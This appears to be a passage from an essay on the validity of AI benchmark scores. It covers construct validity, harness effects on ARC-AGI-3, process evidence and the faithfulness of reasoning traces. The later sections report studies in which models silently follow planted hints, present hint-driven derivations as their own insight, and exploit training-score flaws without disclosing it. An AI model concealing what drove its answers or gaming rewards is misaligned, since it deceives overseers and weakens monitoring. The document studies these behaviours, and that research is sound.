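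The labels also need some caution. The labelling model agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but a category with five questions among 194,955 would probably not appear in that sample. The agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the model recognised rare topics. However, the model often applied labels too freely. It labelled 9,502 questions as tests of processing several kinds of data, such as images and sound, when most of them only described an image in words. This tendency makes the zero counts more believable.

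High scores on these six benchmarks provide no evidence about loss of control, and adding another 100,000 questions of the same kind would only make the scores more precise. This conclusion is narrower than Caban's version but still useful.

### Benchmarks that share a name

Even where tests for a construct exist, they may not measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because answer formatting seemed to distort the rankings. They then measured how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models.

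Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but many safety benchmarks did not. For refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, correlations between tests of the same kind were often close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one refusal test could be near the bottom of another. Someone who chose a model based on one of these scores might have chosen differently using another test with the same label.

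For the capability labels, by contrast, reasoning tests correlated as strongly with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests, so the convergent evidence was good but the discriminant evidence was poor. In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues predicted held-back answers to individual items from either one ability shared by both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. They measured the predictions by the chance that a correct answer received a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one. Separate abilities raised this chance by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. The gain was 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), so the method can separate two constructs when models differ on them.

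Part of the agreement between benchmarks came from their format. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared construct did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The multiple-choice version of the SGBench benchmark tests refusal, but its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests in which a language model grades free answers. Because format is irrelevant to refusal, this is direct evidence of construct-irrelevant variance.

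The weak correlations among safety tests are harder to interpret. Each bias benchmark may cover a different part of a broad construct, so that it underrepresents "bias" but perhaps measures its own part well. Alternatively, format and other irrelevant influences may obscure what the tests have in common. Desai and colleagues do not treat the weak correlations as proof that the tests are badly constructed, because what counts as a safe response can depend on the task, the user and the norms someone applies. They did not control for general ability, which could make reasoning and knowledge look alike in these data even if the two were separate.

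### Safety scores that partly measure reasoning

BBQ is a clearer case. One of its items states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have reasoned badly about what the passage implies. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

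Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method that the Allen Institute for AI published in September 2026, led to the same conclusion by another route. It builds on item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. BenchMIRT allows several abilities to contribute to one item. With two abilities, models of this type usually have the form

log(P / (1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d.

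Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's strengths in the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's weights for those abilities, and d is its difficulty. Suppose an item in a safety test has a weight of 0.2 for safety and 1 for reasoning. Raising a model's reasoning by one unit multiplies its odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, while raising its safety by one unit multiplies them by only about 1.2. A developer could then raise the model's safety score considerably by improving only its reasoning.

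Ai2 applied the method to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten testing safety and six testing reasoning. The researchers did not specify which benchmark was supposed to measure which ability. Two main dimensions emerged, corresponding to safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks aligned with their intended dimension, but BBQ aligned much more with reasoning.

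WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, also aligned more with reasoning, but in reverse. Models with stronger reasoning scored worse because WMDP counts any failure to supply the dangerous knowledge as a good result. A weak model can therefore look safe just because it doesn't know the answer. This is irrelevant easiness if the claim is that the model refuses to help with weapons. If the claim is only that the model can't currently provide such help, not knowing the answer supports it as well as refusing does, and the score is fair.

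Ai2 similarly concludes only that one score may combine several signals, not that the benchmarks are flawed. Calling a statistical dimension "safety" is also an interpretation that needs its own evidence. But two research groups, using different methods, found the same problem with BBQ, so a low BBQ score alone is weak evidence that a model is biased.

### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can cause irrelevant difficulty, just as wordy questions can. One sign of this is that GPT-6 Astra scored very differently in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, as did its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, but Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached this score only in the harness that preserves its reasoning. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator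 Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. Human players remember their reasoning between moves. Letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material roughly tripled its score.

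ARC Prize's detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's complaint. In the standard harness, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning-effort setting. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The model could evidently work out the games, and losing its earlier work lowered its scores.

But ARC Prize uses the standard harness to give every model the same minimal interface, and it believes that a system with human-like general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. If the construct includes keeping good notes, then 70.3% reflects a real weakness. The other harness also lets a company's own engineering contribute to the score, which makes it harder to compare the models alone. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

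The choice of harness can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. On ARC Prize's overall list, which does not label the harnesses, GPT-6.2 leads with 100.00% to Claude's 97.72%. The same list shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September. In the standard harness, they rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

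### An irrelevant passage in an economics examination

Sometimes the same result fits both threats. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. He made a second version of each by adding a passage that looked relevant but was not needed, leaving the correct answer and the method unchanged. The passage typically added 37 words to a 226-word problem. He gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request to explain the answer, and repeated every question five times.

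The models answered 58.7% of the original problems correctly, and the extra passage lowered this by 12.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, with one losing 27.3 points. The other model gained 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points and those without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss from the extra passage.

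One can regard this as irrelevant difficulty, because the passage has nothing to do with the economics, just as long sentences have nothing to do with science. Exam questions also conventionally include only facts that have a purpose, so a model trained on thousands of them may reasonably try to use everything. On this reading, the lower score underestimates the models' knowledge of economics, and the original version is the better test.

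On the opposite reading, the original problems underrepresent economic reasoning, and 58.7% is too high as a measure of it. Real economic problems come mixed with irrelevant facts, and a large part of an economist's skill is seeing which facts matter. A test without the irrelevant facts leaves that skill out. Akimitsu leans towards this view. He built the test to separate models that work out an answer from the economic mechanism from those that recall a familiar pattern, and he argues that the passage diverts the reasoning itself.

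His strongest evidence comes from the written explanations. A second language model compared them with the reference solutions and judged 57.9% of the derivations correct for the original problems and 45.9% with the extra passage. The final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the passage (84.6%) as without it (85.9%). So the models were mostly reasoning coherently towards a wrong answer, not slipping at the end of a sound derivation. This rules out some trivial explanations, such as trouble with the answer format, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a good student who misreads a question does the same.

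Another result gives only weak support to the idea that models rely on recalled patterns. The passage lowered scores by 17.6 points on the problems that a model had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those it had rated hardest, as one would expect if models solved familiar-looking problems by recalling patterns. But the models never solved 42.3% of the hardest group even without the passage, so their scores on those problems could not fall. When Akimitsu excluded such cases, the trend became weaker and only marginally significant.

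Researchers could give both versions to trained economists. If their accuracy barely fell, ignoring such passages would look like a normal part of competence in the subject, whereas a loss similar to the models' would suggest that the passages themselves were confusing. Researchers could also warn the models that some of the information may be irrelevant. If accuracy recovered, the models would have the skill and merely follow the wrong convention. If it did not, the case that they lack the ability would be much stronger.

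Until then, the answer depends on the claim, as it did with Messick's example of mathematical communication. If the claim is that a model can carry out a derivation from a clean statement of the problem, the passage adds irrelevant difficulty. If the claim is that it can reason about economic problems as people meet them at work, the original test is too narrow. Anyone who calls a high score "graduate-level economic reasoning" is making the broader claim and should count the 12 points against it. Akimitsu had to look beyond the final answers to establish even this much, because scores fall by a similar amount whether a model misunderstands the economics or misjudges what the examiner wants.

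## Process evidence and when a score needs it

The written derivations that Akimitsu examined are a kind of process evidence, meaning evidence about how a test taker produced its responses. In Messick's theory, process evidence supports the substantive aspect of validity. If the interpretation of a score refers to a process, such as reasoning, Messick wanted both a theory of that process and empirical evidence that test takers use it when they answer.

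Messick wrote that "direct probes and modeling of the processes underlying test responses" were possibly more illuminating than any other evidence, including correlations, group comparisons and experiments. The simplest method he suggested was to ask people how they had solved an item or to have them think aloud while solving it.

### Breaking a task into steps

Messick took the idea of construct representation from the psychologist Susan Embretson, who introduced it in 1983. A researcher identifies the mental steps a task requires and combines them into a model of how people solve it. The test represents its construct to the extent that people's answers depend on the steps, strategies and knowledge in that model.

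Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* collects work of this kind from educational testing. In one chapter, Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy describe a 1990 study by Carpenter, Just and Shell of matrix puzzles, which show a grid of figures with one missing. The researchers wrote a computer program that solved the puzzles with explicit rules and a list of goals. It solved about as many as high-scoring college students did, and its success rates on the individual puzzles correlated 0.9 with theirs. A weaker version, which had fewer rules and could keep track of fewer goals, tended to miss the puzzles that lower-scoring students missed. Carpenter and colleagues took these results as evidence that matrix tests mainly measure working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time.

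A model of the steps also predicts which items will be hard. In a common statistical version, the difficulty of item i is

bᵢ = c + qᵢ₁η₁ + qᵢ₂η₂ + …

Here qᵢ₁ is the number of times the item requires step 1, η₁ is the difficulty that each use of that step adds, and c is a constant. Suppose each extra rule in a matrix puzzle adds 0.8 to its difficulty. A puzzle with three rules should then be 1.6 units harder than a puzzle with one, and anyone's odds of solving it should be about a fifth as high. If the measured difficulties follow such predictions, they support the theory. If puzzles with tiny figures are hard however few rules they contain, the test partly measures eyesight. Researchers can check this using only right and wrong answers, if they know which steps each item requires.

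### What the testing Standards require

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to Padilla and Benítez's *Validity evidence based on response processes* (2014), the 1999 edition was the first to treat response processes as a separate source of validity evidence. The 2014 edition appears to be the latest, and NCME still presents it as current in *Testing Standards*. In 2024, AERA introduced the committee revising the *Standards* in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still asking their members to comment on proposed changes.

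The 2014 Standards describe process evidence as concerning the fit between the construct and what test takers actually do. Their example also applies to AI benchmarks. If a test is meant to assess mathematical reasoning, someone has to find out whether test takers reason about the material or follow a standard algorithm that works only for those particular items.

Standard 1.12 requires theoretical or empirical evidence about test takers' psychological processes only if the case for an interpretation depends on premises about those processes. The same requirement applies to the people who mark the answers. For example, judges who are supposed to assess the content of an essay should not be influenced by the handwriting. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that uses a language model as its grader would also need evidence about the grader.

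Researchers who test people seldom collect process evidence either. Padilla and Benítez cite a 2007 review that found it in only 1.8% of papers on validity. They also searched for studies published after the 1999 edition of the Standards and found 63, most of them about health questionnaires. Benchmark developers who report only final answers are following common practice in human testing, though that practice falls short of the Standards.

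### Asking people how they solved a problem

In another chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's book, Jacqueline Leighton gives a typical school problem. A recipe needs 2½ cups of cocoa to serve 4 people, so how many cups will serve 60? The options are 10, 15, 24 and 37.5. A pupil can divide 60 by 4 and multiply by 2½ to get 37.5. But a pupil who understands nothing about proportions might also choose 37.5, because it is the only option with a fraction, like the 2½ in the question.

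A think-aloud study can tell these two pupils apart. The pupil talks while working, and the interviewer says almost nothing except "keep talking" after about ten seconds of silence, because a request for explanations might lead the pupil to make up a theory. Before the session, the researchers write down the steps they expect, and afterward at least two raters judge how closely the transcript matches them. Leighton recommends moderately difficult problems, because people have to work through them deliberately enough to put their thoughts into words. The match is rarely perfect. In a study of architectural design problems that Kane and Mislevy describe, 71% of the examinees' coded remarks fitted the researchers' model of the task.

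In a cognitive interview, people complete the test under normal conditions and then answer questions about it. The interviewer might ask what they thought "health" meant in a question, how sure they are of an answer, or how they arrived at it. Padilla and Benítez suggest 20 to 50 interviews are usually enough, and researchers should stop once new interviews produce no new findings. In one such study, people who lived alone and people who lived with others used different psychological processes to answer questions about family support, so the same score might mean different things in the two groups.

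Response times and eye movements provide less direct evidence because they have to be interpreted. A long pause, for example, could mean careful thought, confusion or boredom. The developers of a mathematics and reading test for adults in Massachusetts used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading the questions, making no effort or running out of time, and rejected all three explanations. Carpenter and colleagues recorded eye movements during the matrix puzzles and found that successful solvers mostly discovered the rules one at a time, as the researchers' program did.

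A more basic problem with verbal reports is that people may not know how they reached an answer. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who explain their behaviour often give their own naive theories of it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that accuracy depends on how researchers obtain the reports. They pointed to a card-sorting experiment in which people's stated rules had seemed unrelated to what they did. Other researchers found that the participants had misunderstood the rules. With clearer instructions, people correctly described the rule behind their sorting in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

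That defence is strongest for reports that people give while they are working. Afterwards, a pupil may say "I set up an equation and solved it", which summarises the work and may be only a guess about it. Leighton complains that many studies cite Ericsson and Simon but rely on questions asked afterwards. Padilla and Benítez recommend interviews after the test, though they warn that an unskilled interviewer can induce the answers. Their advice conflicts with Leighton's complaint less than it seems to, because cognitive interviews grew out of survey research, which is mainly concerned with how respondents understood a question. People can often explain later what a word meant to them, even if they can't retrace how they solved a problem.

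Messick's simplest method, asking people how they solved an item, is therefore weakest for problem solving. Follow-up questions to a language model also come after the answer, so the model's account of its method is open to Nisbett and Wilson's objection. Ericsson and Simon's reply doesn't necessarily apply to language models, because their evidence concerns human working memory.

### Testing the argument for process evidence

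Someone who says that a benchmark score shows reasoning assumes that the model used reasoning to reach the correct answers. But the model could have reached the same answers through other processes, so the claim needs evidence that separates reasoning from those processes.

How much the claim assumes depends on the construct. Kane and Mislevy distinguish interpretations based on a detailed model of a process, such as the steps of adding two-digit numbers, from interpretations based on a broad trait, such as reading ability. Nobody has a complete model of how people read, but researchers can still check that answers on a reading test depend on things like recognising words and following the grammar, and that readers can't answer from what they already know about the topic. "Reasoning" in a language model is also a broad trait. A developer who claims that a model reasons doesn't have to describe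 exactly how, but does have to rule out the plausible shortcuts.

A model can give correct answers without using the process a test is meant to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study in which researchers gave several models tests of understanding other people's thoughts. LLaMA2-70B, an older model from Meta, did badly on most of them but beat both GPT-4 and human participants at recognising a faux pas, a remark that someone makes without realising it will hurt. The model had a rigid tendency to answer that characters didn't know things, which happened to be correct on this test. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, the model failed to adjust its answers.

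Shortcuts are less plausible on some items than on others. If the answer to a new mathematics problem is a long, unusual number, a model is unlikely to guess it, although the model may still find the answer through a numerical pattern. Wrong answers can also mislead. Lin recounts a dispute over puzzles that some researchers took as evidence of basic limits in models' reasoning. A critic pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution, yet the benchmark had marked models as failing them.

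Probability theory shows what kind of evidence the claim needs. Let R be the hypothesis that the model reasoned and S the hypothesis that it used a particular shortcut. Then

odds of R over S after the answer = odds before × P(correct | R) / P(correct | S).

Suppose reasoning gives the correct answer on 90% of the items and the shortcut gives it on 85%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by only about 1.06. If the answers are treated as independent, even ten correct answers in a row would not double the odds. Suppose the developers then write new items on which the shortcut works only 20% of the time, while reasoning still works on 90%. Each correct answer now multiplies the odds by 4.5, and two in a row multiply them by about 20.

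Final answers can therefore reveal something about the process if reasoning and shortcuts would lead to different answers on the items. This was true of the extra faux pas stories and of the FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI held back from OpenAI. We need evidence that separates reasoning from shortcuts, and looking at the model's working is only one way to get it.

Ercikan and Pellegrino hold that no other evidence can replace evidence about response processes, and that the other kinds have "questionable value" without it. Messick was willing to do without any one kind of evidence as long as the rest made rival explanations implausible. His position seems more reasonable for benchmarks, since a good result on held-back problems can make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for a high score even if nobody looks at how the model solved the problems.

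New test items can only rule out shortcuts that someone has thought of. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one FrontierMath problem with the help of an old preprint. The mathematician who wrote the problem didn't know about the preprint, so he could not have guarded against it. Examining how a test taker works is especially valuable because it can uncover shortcuts that no one anticipated.

### When the outcome is enough

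The Standards make an exception when people can solve a problem in several ways and the construct concerns only whether they solved it. Evidence about the process then has no part in the validity argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that it came from work with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

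The claim that the theorem is proved needs no evidence about how Claude works. People need to know that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking software is sound, but they can establish both without knowing where the proof came from.

The claim that Claude found the proof unaided is about the process, so checking the Lean code cannot settle it. The available process evidence contradicts it. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This account was given after the event by someone who works for the company. Records of his exchanges with Claude would show more precisely who contributed which ideas. Whether Claude had help matters to anyone who expects it to prove another famous conjecture without a mathematician to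 guide it.

Purely predictive uses of a score are similar. Messick noted that the influence of reading on scores is a fault in a test of subject knowledge alone, but not when the aim is only to predict performance at something that requires both reading and subject knowledge.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of customer requests a model will resolve. The model resolves 90% of familiar requests by matching them to old cases, but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 80% of requests are familiar, the model resolves 78% of all requests (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). A trial on a large random sample of recent requests will give roughly this figure, and the company can use it to plan staffing without knowing that the model relies on matching.

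The forecast stays accurate only while the mix of requests stays the same. If a new product reduces the familiar share to 30%, the model will resolve just 48% of requests. The company could predict this drop if it knew how the model worked, but it could also run a trial on the new requests, which is often cheaper. Process evidence is most useful for prediction when nobody can test the new conditions in advance.

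### When a model works differently from a person

Lin objects to giving models tests that psychologists developed for people. These tests presuppose that certain human processes produce the answers, but a model may produce the same answers through a different mechanism. Lin calls this "mechanistic substitution" and compares it to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unintended movements. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future" because of statistical associations between words. Human anxiety presupposes things like a persisting self and a body that a threat can harm, and Lin argues that nobody has shown that language models have these.

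Lin supports this with examples of how easily answers can change. In one study of moral dilemmas, replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. If the answers came from weighing lives against each other, the labels should have made no difference. Much of this evidence comes from models several generations old, so it shows how a test can mislead but not how today's models answer.

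One can reply that a process need not be human to count as an example of a construct. A pocket calculator adds numbers, though not the way a child does. Many constructs are defined by what they do. If reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from the premises, in both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and changing those conclusions when the premises change, then anything that does this reliably is reasoning, whatever its mechanism. Lin partly accepts this and recommends developing "computational analogs" of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism.

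The reply works well for reasoning. Lin contrasts psychological processes with predicting the next token, but prediction only describes the form of a model's output. To predict the next line of a new proof, a model may have to work out what follows from the previous lines. Whether two processes count as similar also depends on how finely one compares them. Carpenter and colleagues' matrix program had no neurons, yet psychologists used it as a model of human thinking because it applied similar rules and kept track of similar goals.

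The same reply is weaker for anxiety if the word's meaning includes feeling threatened, because talking and acting like an anxious person would then not be enough. Even for reasoning, a functional definition only removes the requirement that the process be human. The process still has to work across all the cases the definition covers. A model that solved the cocoa problem by a method no pupil has used would understand proportions in the functional sense if the method worked for any recipe and any number of guests. If the model chose 37.5 because no other option had a fraction, it would fail once the wrong options had fractions too.

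## Reasoning traces as process evidence

Many current language models write out their working before they answer, sometimes at length. One could therefore object that process evidence already exists and evaluators only need to read it, for instance in the unscored explanations that models write for FrontierMath.

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each token the model produces depends on the text so far, so it can write down a result in the trace and rely on it later. This makes a trace more like a pupil's rough work than an interview after the test. But Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a trace can let us inspect parts of the process without being a faithful record of it.

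Suppose a model answers the earlier recipe problem by writing "60 ÷ 4 = 15, and 15 × 2½ = 37.5". Every step is correct, so the trace is valid. (Validity here concerns the steps of one argument, whereas Messick's validity concerns the interpretation of a score.) If this calculation determined the answer, the trace is also faithful. But if the model chose 37.5 because it was the only option with a fraction, the same trace is valid but unfaithful. An expert can check whether the trace is valid by reading it, but not whether it is faithful, because the text is identical in both cases.

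### Correct answers with flawed arguments

How often a correct answer comes with a flawed argument depends heavily on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared two kinds of task. For mathematics, it used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's solution with a reference solution and judged both the answer and the argument. For every model, it was extremely rare for one to be right and the other wrong.

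The other task was to judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, a job developers often give models when training other models. Each model wrote a critique before choosing. Human annotators had written critiques of the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare the reasons as well as the choices. Flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those made by a small model trained specifically for judging. In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The model picked the right one for its better structure and stated that both were factually correct, but the human annotator wrote that the other response contained historical errors.

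This method can wrongly penalize a model for giving a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. However, when Wang and colleagues tested it on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, comparing the main points gave the right verdict on 45, so such errors probably don't account for most of the mismatch.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by the size of the answer space, the set of answers a model could give. Let v be the share of items on which a model reasons validly, and assume that valid reasoning always gives the correct answer. Let g be the chance that a flawed argument reaches the correct answer anyway. Then

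share of correct answers with flawed arguments = (1 − v)g / (v + (1 − v)g).

Suppose v is 60% and a flawed argument reaches the correct answer no more often than a guess would. With two possible answers, g is 1/2 and 25% of the correct answers come with flawed arguments. With four options the share is 14%, and with a thousand equally likely answers it is below 0.1%.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit this explanation. It chose the better response about 82% of the time, and Wang and colleagues found that its wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. If all of them did, a flawed critique still led to the correct choice about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A correct answer on a multiple-choice benchmark such as GPQA is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer to an open numerical problem. The same is true of a correct result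 on a safety test that records only whether the model refused.

Real errors aren't random guesses, though, and many do no harm. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics problems from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model made the error while exploring an idea or later repaired it. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions, about 1% of those with correct answers, lacked a sound argument for the answer.

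Both of these solutions reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, helped by the small number of possible answers. One problem asked which property of a violin changes when the player fits a mute, and whether it goes up or down. The model correctly answered that a resonance frequency goes down, but its argument was about an amplitude. The other problem asked how many values in a series lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of them were identical, but its count was still right because the two values were about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14.

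The mismatch rate in the same data is thus 16% if any false statement counts, or 1% if it must be one that the answer depends on. Both figures are approximate, because physicists and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79% of the time, and Yeadon himself decided the label for 16 of the 24. The reviewers also knew the correct answers, which may have made them less alert to errors in solutions that ended correctly.

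### Written proofs in 2025 and 2026

Models are less likely to succeed by luck in a contest that asks for proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced olympiad contestants graded the proofs. The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%, and seven models scored below 5%. Yet leading models at the time performed about as well as top human contestants in competitions that required only numerical answers.

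The graders noticed that models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, which helps to explain the gap. Such a pattern can be enough to find a number, but it doesn't prove the general claim. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

For the strongest models, this gap has since closed on olympiad problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 edition of the same contest, and that people reviewed the grades. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under a rule that gave no points to a proof missing any essential step. So the 2025 results are no longer evidence that leading models find answers they can't justify. But a model that can write a valid proof on request may still have used a shortcut on a test that asked only for a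 number.

Polished working is also still a poor sign that a proof is valid. For another test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, researchers altered statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or said it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. These results date from May 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. But every "proof" of a false statement contains an error, however convincing it looks, so someone has to check the steps.

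### Experiments with planted hints

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need evidence, independent of the trace, about what caused the answer. One way to get it is to plant a cause themselves. Suppose a model answers D to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a hint that points to B, such as an answer tag in the data around the question. If the model now reliably answers B, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

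In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models with six types of hint and found that models that used a hint often disclosed it in fewer than 20% of cases. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), training that rewarded correct answers made the traces more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The models also exploited flaws in the scoring of their training tasks without mentioning it in their traces. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading traces can reveal undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out.

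The newest results vary widely between models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, each on 60 GPQA questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time. They planted a wrong answer as a hint in the data around each question and counted how often the model chose it without acknowledging the hint. They then subtracted the rate at which the model chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most.

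Some researchers object that such experiments set too strict a standard. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trace can omit one influence and still contain steps that help to produce the answer. A hint may even have its effect through those steps, for example by leading the model to examine option B first. This is a fair objection to calling the whole trace a fabrication, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to rule out a shortcut, because the omitted influence may be the shortcut.

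Dhoot and colleagues also followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. After an early stage of training on example responses, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After a later stage, which trained it to produce preferred responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a derivation that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

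An expert could catch such a derivation because the hinted answer was wrong and any argument for it had to contain an error. A leaked answer key is normally right, so a model that had memorised it could write a valid derivation of an answer it already knew, and checking the steps would not reveal the memorisation. The hint experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to detect contamination from the trace.

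### When a model has to write out its working

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that unfaithful traces can still be informative if the task is too hard to do without them. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it, but if the hint requires a long calculation, the model has to do that calculation in its trace, where a reader can see it.

Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models, so Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment with their wider range of models. They replaced the plain hint with a calculation whose result identified the wrong option. For most models, the rate of silently following the hint fell to about the level without a hint. GPT-5.5's excess over that level fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but almost always disclosed them. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with an excess of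 17 points on a somewhat different kind of hint.

These results support the argument, but the experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for them. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't work the hint out silently, or because having to spell out what it is doing makes it less likely to follow a hint.

It's also hard to predict which tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much writing helped by subtracting a model's accuracy when it had to answer immediately from its accuracy when it could write a trace first. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A calculation that one model has to write down may therefore not appear in another's trace. An evaluator would need to repeat the measurement for each model and type of task,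 and a problem that forces today's models to show their working may not force later models to.

The models often mentioned a hint even when they could have worked it out silently. For every model and type of calculation, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it stayed at or below 30%. This is encouraging for anyone who reads traces, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that the models seem to mention hints out of habit, not necessity. If developers penalised models for traces that revealed bad behaviour, the models could learn to omit the evidence and keep the behaviour.

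Training can also increase disclosure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model learning arithmetic from problems with hints, 75% of them correct. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow the hints but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training substantially raised the rate of disclosure. Because disclosure depends on training, an evaluator has to check how faithful a particular model's traces are.

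### The case for evaluating the process

Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should assess a model's process as well as its answer. They define reasoning as a search that passes through intermediate states. Starting from a problem x, the model produces s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, choosing each step based on the previous result. It stops at the first state that meets a condition set by the problem. The number of steps isn't fixed in advance, because harder problems need longer searches.

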